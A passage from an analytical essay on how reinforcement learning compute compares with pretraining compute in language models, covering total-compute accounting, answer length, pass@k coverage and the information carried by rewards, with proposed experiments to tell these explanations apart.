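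Epoch AI suggests in its reply that a newer training recipe could double the RL slope. If it does, Ord's method implies that increasing RL compute by 1.5 orders of magnitude would match increasing pretraining compute by one, and a thousandfold increase in RL compute would match one step in the GPT series.

Other readers disputed how much such a step still improves a model. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, so pretraining seemed to help as much as before. Ord answered that GPT-4 had been so far ahead of GPT-3.5 that people needed new benchmarks, and that GPT-4.5 had not created such a need. If Ord is right, matching a step in pretraining should now take less RL compute, because the gain to match is smaller.

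### Converting RL compute to total compute

So far each stage has been measured against itself. A developer pays for both, and until 2025 the RL stage was so small that its growth barely registered in the total. If RL ends at a fraction r of pretraining compute, it has raised total training compute by

log10(1 + r) orders of magnitude

however many orders RL itself has grown. The table applies this to the runs with usable figures.

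| Run | RL as a share of pretraining | Orders of magnitude added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Under 0.0001 |
| R1-Zero, FLOP from the published settings | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 0.4% | 0.002 |
| R1-Zero, GPU-hours | 3.8% | 0.016 |
| A model with RL at a tenth of pretraining | 10% | 0.04 |
| R1, Epoch AI's early estimate | 20% | 0.08 |
| A model with equal stages | 100% | 0.30 |

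The shares for the Microsoft and Nvidia models come from Epoch AI and depend on the same assumptions about hardware efficiency, which probably make Nvidia's share too high.

These additions cover the whole RL stage, and the part between the two human marks is smaller. Measured in GPU-hours, and assuming every step used the same amount, R1-Zero's climb from 38% to 73% has a total-compute width of 0.01. If o3's RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the straight line through the o3 chart implies that the model reached 73% when RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute, and that its climb from 38% has a total-compute width of 0.004. If the widths in the GPT-4.5 table are right, making the same climb by extending pretraining would have multiplied total compute by between 7 and 220.

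Ord fully accepts this and therefore considers RL worthwhile so far. In one illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. The developer uses about 9% more training compute once and gets a gain that would otherwise take three times as many tokens on every question.

None of these figures includes the compute used in experiments leading up to a successful run. Epoch AI notes that laboratories may have to run many trials in parallel to find good problems and rewards, and that the total compute might far exceed that of the final run. Pretraining also requires experiments, but they probably add proportionally more compute for a new method whose final run is small.

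### When RL catches up with pretraining

RL stays cheap only while it is small. The next tenfold increase multiplies total compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

which is 1.09 when RL starts at 1% of pretraining, 1.8 at 10%, and 5.5 once the stages are equal. After that it approaches the full factor of ten.

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were moving quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions. A few months later, Epoch AI estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months and might reach the scale of the largest training runs within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year. The 2.0 to 2.3 orders of magnitude from OpenAI's charts would take 6 to 12 months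 at the earlier pace and between three and four years at fourfold a year.

xAI seems to have arrived early. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange, and Ord reads it as suggesting that the two were about equal. What they were equal in makes a large difference. If the bars stand for GPU-hours, and xAI's RL used its processors as inefficiently as DeepSeek's did relative to pretraining, Grok 4's RL would have been only about 9% of its pretraining in FLOP. Money follows GPU-hours, though, so on the developer's bill the stages would still be equal.

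In late 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. In the October version of the essay, Ord expected one more tenfold increase in RL compute that would add relatively little to the total. In the November version, Ord allowed for a tenfold or a hundredfold increase. By Ord's estimate, RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase, starting from equal RL and pretraining compute, would multiply the total by about 500,000. Ord compared the millionfold increase to replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs used to train Grok 4 with five datacentres the size of the original. These figures assume that one GPT-sized gain takes a millionfold increase in RL compute. If it took only a thousandfold increase, the gain would multiply the total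 by about 500, which is still ten times the factor of 50 needed through pretraining.

The disclosures of late 2026 are only indirect evidence here, because most of them concern pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on the RL stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Comparing models' losses can still show how much improvement came without better pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and attributes much of the difference to RL. Mowshowitz sees little change in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training stages and the move to reasoning models.

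Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, for open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the open-weight frontier as a whole. That half includes gains from longer answers and better fine-tuning data as well as RL, so it is an upper bound on RL's share of the capability gain, and we can infer little from it about RL's share of the compute.

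Few absolute figures are available. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If that total covers both pretraining and RL, and each used the same amount, RL would have used up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as R1-Zero. The equal split is a guess. OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, and a larger pretraining run could lower RL's share of compute even if RL compute grew. A policy limiting pretraining could raise that share. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that such a limit would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL.

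### Whether RL gets credit for what pretraining paid for

One objection to the total-compute width of 0.01 is that it attributes the whole rise from 15.6% to 77.9% to RL while counting only the RL hours as the compute behind that rise. This leaves out the pretrained model's contribution. R1-Zero's RL needed little compute because DeepSeek had already used 2.66 million GPU-hours to train the base model.

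Pretraining can be credited with most of R1-Zero's score, although nearly all of the visible improvement happened during RL. Pretraining alone gave 15.6%, and adding RL raised that to 77.9%. RL on an untrained network would score zero, because the network would never produce a correct answer to reward. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint product in game theory, averages what each contributor adds when it comes first and when it comes last. By this measure, pretraining gets (15.6 + 77.9) / 2, or about 47 points, and RL gets (0 + 62.3) / 2, or about 31.

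The argument is less convincing as a claim about how much extra compute a developer needs. DeepSeek already had V3-Base and would have trained it anyway for use as an ordinary chat model. For a developer in that position, going from competent student to olympiad level took only 2–3% more compute. The figure doesn't apply to a developer who lacks such a model or has already made the RL gains that take little compute.

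Pretraining compute also does not predict how well a model will perform after RL. Qwen2.5-32B has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3-Base. A similar RL run took it to 47%, compared with 78% for V3-Base. V3-Base is a much larger network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it was trained on different data, so the two models were quite unequal starting points for RL despite their similar pretraining compute.

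A fairer total-compute width would let both stages grow together. If each adds its own number of points per order of magnitude and the effects simply add up, multiplying both budgets by ten gains the sum of the two slopes:

total-compute width = 35 / (m_RL + m_pre)

A tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points for RL, based on OpenAI's charts, and 15 to 27 points for pretraining, based on GPT-4.5. If both stages grow together, the climb from 38% to 73% takes 0.8 to 1.1 orders of magnitude of total compute, or roughly a tenfold increase. This estimate is crude because it adds slopes from different models, and because in the chess experiments better pretraining made scores rise faster with RL compute. It applies to a developer who can no longer expand one stage without noticeably raising total compute, as OpenAI still could in 2024 and DeepSeek could when it trained R1-Zero.

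## What reinforcement learning changes in the model, and how that affects the width

A developer can measure an RL width without knowing why the score rises, but needs an explanation to predict the width for another model or method. RL may teach a model to make use of longer answers, or to choose more reliably among methods it already has. The reward may also carry so little information that learning is slow whatever the model learns. All three explanations could be true at once, but they predict different widths.

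### Longer thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of longer thinking from those of better thinking in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by comparing it with the model its RL started from. Ord assumed this was the October 2024 release of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Sonnet 3.7's score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended that line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

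| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| A mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The mock AIME split is probably too extreme, because a straight line is unreliable near a score of zero. Ord found that an S-curve gave a larger gain at equal length, though still well below the gain from longer answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated a roughly even split, using Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off as the midpoint. That version still wrote about twice as much as the older model, so the half they attributed to RL included some benefit from length.

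Sonnet's figures can't give a width, because they describe two finished models with an unknown amount of RL between them. R1-Zero's record allows a rough calculation. Between steps 2,000 and 8,000, its score rose by 22 points. If its answers lengthened steadily, they grew from about 2,250 to 7,500 tokens over the same period. Let b be the points gained from a tenfold increase in steps at constant length, and i the points gained from a tenfold increase in length:

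22 = b × log10(8,000 / 2,000) + i × log10(7,500 / 2,250) = 0.60 b + 0.52 i

At constant length, every step uses the same compute, so the width from 38% to 73% is 35 / b. The table shows how strongly the width depends on i, which nobody has measured for R1-Zero.

| Points per tenfold increase in length (i) | Points from longer answers | Points from better answers | RL width at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
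| 10 | 5 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 16 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 39, matching the mock AIME split | 20 | 2 | 12 |

The same stretch of training has a width of 1.7 orders of magnitude in tokens when the growth in answer length is included. Fixing the length would widen the range only if a tenfold increase in length is worth more than about 18 points. If it is worth less, the compute saved by keeping answers short outweighs the points lost. In OpenAI's inference plot, o1 gained 30 points per order of magnitude. At that rate the fixed-length width would be 3.3 orders of magnitude, about twice the measured one, though a half-trained model may gain less from extra length.

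A tight answer limit might also stop the model from ever reaching 73%. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, raising the limit raised the asymptote, so reducing the limit should lower it.

The step from o1 to o3 suggests that later RL improves thinking more than Sonnet's first round did. Ord found that o3 needs a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. If scores rise 30 points with each tenfold increase in length, that saving is worth about 14 points at equal length. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, so the fixed-length width would be about 2.4, or more if o3's newer training data contributed to the gain.

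Epoch AI agrees that RL gains come largely with longer outputs, partly because hard tasks take more steps to complete, but doubts that the extra length is permanent. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Better pretraining and imitation of stronger models' reasoning may explain part of that reduction, so it doesn't measure what RL alone does at fixed length.

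### Training with a fixed answer limit

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a cap on answer length and then tested them with looser and tighter limits. Their fullest results are for Qwen3.5-4B, which they trained with GRPO for 300 steps at a cap of about 8,000 tokens. The scores below cover the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Answer limit during the test | Before this RL | After it |
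|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The same training run improves the model's results at a short test length and worsens them at a long one. At 8,000 tokens, RL takes the model from far below the average entrant to well above. At 64,000 tokens, the model starts above the high mark and gets worse, so there is no width to measure. All 18 main runs, across three model families, showed this reversal.

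The starting model was already a reasoning model, so the experiment is limited evidence about RL on a freshly pretrained one. The starting model averaged 27,000 tokens per answer with a 64,000-token limit, and when the limit was 8,000, 95% of its answers reached it. Much of the 41-point gain at 8,000 tokens could have come from learning to finish within the limit.

Zavidnyi and colleagues checked this by making the untrained model stop and answer at the token limit. At 4,000 tokens, that added 8.9 points, while RL with a 4,000-token cap added 34.8. The trained model had therefore learned to fit useful reasoning into fewer tokens as well as to stop. But in another run, the researchers gave each cut-off training attempt a chance to answer instead of scoring it zero, and the gain at 8,000 tokens disappeared. The model condensed its reasoning only when it was scored zero for running out of tokens.

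RL can thus add far more at a fixed length than the 4 to 9 points in Ord's table, at least when the model can already solve the problems at greater length. Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025) found a smaller effect. It used RL to train a model to control the length of its reasoning, and the model scored 5% better on average than its non-reasoning counterpart. Neither experiment tracks a pretrained model from 38% to 73% at constant length, so the fixed-length width remains an estimate.

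### Selection among methods the model already has

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts fails it almost every time on pass@1, yet it has some way of reaching the answer. If RL makes that way more common, the score rises without the model learning anything new. Researchers look for this by comparing pass@1 with pass@k for large k. For one problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

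Raising p from 1% to 50% adds 49 points to pass@1. It adds only 8 to pass@256, which was already 92%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

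A model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. On two AIME problems, the base model also assigned the RL model's answers about the same probability as its own more likely ones. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, though these samples are small.

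If RL only selects, the base model's coverage (its pass@k at large k) limits how high pass@1 can go. The RL width is then infinite for any model whose coverage is below the high mark. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B-Base solves 32% of AIME 2024 problems with 4 attempts, 51% with 16, 66% with 64 and 76% with 256. Interpolating between these figures suggests that it would need about 6 attempts to reach the low mark (the average entrant) and about 170 to reach the high mark. RL would have to make a single attempt succeed as often as that many attempts by the base model.

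After 200 steps, their mathematics run scored 33%, so one attempt did about as well as 4 from the base model. The run with added programming problems scored 44%, equivalent to about 10 base-model attempts. That second run then began to level off, although its score was still far below the base model's coverage. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with six RL algorithms, which all ended more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Coverage may set an upper limit on RL, but something else stopped these runs far below it.

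One likely reason is that the model rarely produces the methods RL would need to select during training. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, only about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains a success to learn from. Ten passes through the training problems, with 16 attempts per problem in each pass, have only a 15% chance of producing at least one success on that problem. Yet the problem would usually count as solvable under pass@1024.

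The waiting time may also explain why scores rise in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A success that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many attempts to find. If a test's problems were spread evenly across each tenfold range of success rates, each tenfold increase in RL compute would put roughly the same number of new problems within reach. Practice on easier problems presumably raises the success rate on harder ones, so the real curve could be steeper. Better pretraining would make useful methods more common from the start and reduce the width, as it did in the chess experiments.

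*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on such problems needs some external structure before rewards become informative, and proposes a curriculum.

A model that trains on another model's solutions can learn from a problem before it has solved that problem itself. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tested. It could learn methods that it would almost never have produced on its own.

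### Wider coverage on some tasks

Other researchers have reported that RL does extend coverage. Cheng and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found wider coverage after prolonged training, with the largest gains where the base model started low. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who showed that the comparison can change when researchers grade the reasoning as well as the final answer.

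Their own results go both ways. The table compares Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
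| CodeContests, programming | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet, planning | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The same training lowered coverage on all three mathematics tests for Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, so coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons. Coverage clearly rose on BoxNet, and adding programming problems to Qwen's training raised its coverage there to 67%.

The AIME changes are too small to show whether RL changed which problems Qwen can solve. After RL, Qwen no longer solved two of the 30 problems from 2024 that it had solved before, and it solved two from 2025 that it had not. Before RL, it had solved one of the two 2024 problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. After RL, it solved one of the two 2025 problems only once. A problem with no successes in 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 0.3%. The changes in programming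 were larger. The base model solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after RL on the mixed data, every program the model wrote for it exceeded the time limit. On another problem, successes rose from none to 74.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the models used. They took 240 questions from six tests and collected 16 answers to each question from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained one. A language model described the strategy in each answer, then grouped the descriptions without information about which model had written each answer. Binary search and comparing every pair of numbers, for example, counted as different strategies, but the same idea in different notation counted as one.

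The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as selection predicts. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three strategies, and all 16 RL answers used the same one of those three. But across questions, 12.7% of the RL answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question had used.

That 12.7% is weak evidence for new methods. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers. A second set of 16 base answers would also contain strategies missing from the first, and their share would be the natural baseline for the 12.7%.

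Wider coverage doesn't prove that RL created a method either. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model that picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL changes how often the model picks each strategy. Coverage falls if training suppresses a strategy that some test problems need, and rises if training makes a very rare one common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts. Because the analysis assumes a fixed library, it can't rule out new strategies, but it shows that the BoxNet result doesn't require them.

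The difference between a new method and a very rare one matters less for the RL width than for the debate about creativity. In both cases the model needs a great many attempts before its first success, and developers have to pay for them.

### How much information a reward carries

Next-token prediction corrects the model at every token, while RL with checkable answers gives it feedback only on whether the whole answer was right. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) quantifies the difference.

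Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits of information. Text is fairly predictable, so by late in pretraining each new token tells the model only about 3 bits that it didn't already know. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

bits, where p is the model's success rate. This reaches 1 bit at p = 50% and falls to 0.47 at 10% or 90%. If an answer has 10,000 tokens, RL supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For agents whose tasks run to a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million.

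The same calculation with R1-Zero's published settings shows that its 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits of information about correctness, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, V3-Base's pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits. Per token processed, R1-Zero's RL provided about 16,000 times less information than pretraining.

Ord connects this deficit with the shallow slope of OpenAI's RL curves, but a constant deficit would cancel out of the width, so the deficit widens the range only if it grows during training.

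R1-Zero's deficit did grow, because its answers got longer. The average answer had about 1,600 tokens at the low mark and 7,700 at the high mark, so the information per token fell nearly fivefold. If progress depends on the number of graded answers, this drop accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.4 orders of magnitude in R1-Zero's token width.

A rising success rate can add to this. If a model goes from solving half of its training problems to 90% of them, each verdict carries less than half as much information, which adds at most 0.3 of an order of magnitude. A developer can avoid much of that loss by replacing solved problems with harder ones.

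#### Whether all bits are worth the same

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation for why RL often works very quickly. Models can improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining could hardly match, even though ten of R1-Zero's steps would supply at most 5,120 bits. The essay argues that nearly all of those bits concern success at the task. Most of the bits in pretraining help the model predict wording that has no bearing on whether it can solve a problem, and they dilute the useful ones.

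The best evidence for this reply comes from fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. This method corrects every token, so it should easily beat RL if the amount of information is what matters. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, it works less well in practice, but the essay gives no figures and describes itself as speculative.

Ord similarly concedes that success is almost always relevant to a task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. He guesses that the shortage of information limits how broadly RL improves a model. RL can take a model very far in the subjects it trains on, but pretraining improves a model in thousands of subjects at once. If so, a narrow RL width on the AIME would be a poor guide to how quickly RL raises general ability.

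Results from Cheng and colleagues partly support this. Training Qwen on mathematics, with no planning problems, raised its score on a planning test from 54% to 66% but lowered its score on a test of using software tools from 31% to 23%. Training Gemma on the same problems lowered its planning score and raised its tool-use score. RL in one subject evidently affects others, but much less predictably than it affects the subject itself.

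The reply also implies that the width depends mostly on how relevant the pretraining was, because a few million well-aimed bits are enough only if the pretrained model is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that developers now train models on task-like text before RL to bring them closer to that behaviour. The extra mathematical text in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues had that effect.

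### Telling the explanations apart

Longer thinking is the easiest of the three to test on a compute curve. A developer would save checkpoints throughout an RL run, test each one at several answer-length limits, and plot one curve per limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this way, but only on selected and final checkpoints. If scores rose without a limit but stayed flat at every fixed limit, nearly all of the improvement would come from length. If the fixed-limit curves rose as steeply as the unrestricted one, length would explain very little. The training run would need a generous length cap so that the model did not learn to stop early.

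Testing whether RL only selects among solutions the pretrained model can already produce requires sorting the exam problems by how often that model solves them. If so, RL should raise the success rate first on problems the model solved one time in ten, and later on those it solved one time in a hundred or a thousand, with each group needing up to ten times as much compute as the one before. Problems far beyond the pretrained model's reach should stay unsolved. If they improved at the same time as the rest, RL would be doing more than selecting. The test would need many more than 30 problems and 1,024 attempts at each, because a success rate of one in 10,000 looks the same as zero in so few attempts.

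A developer could test the information explanation by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with short answers and one with long ones, and testing both at the same answer length. If information is the bottleneck, their scores should follow the same curve when plotted against the number of graded answers, but different curves when plotted against FLOP. A developer could also train a model with several levels of partial credit, so that each reward can carry more than one bit. If that model needed just as many answers to climb from 38% to 73%, a shortage of bits would be an unlikely reason for the width.
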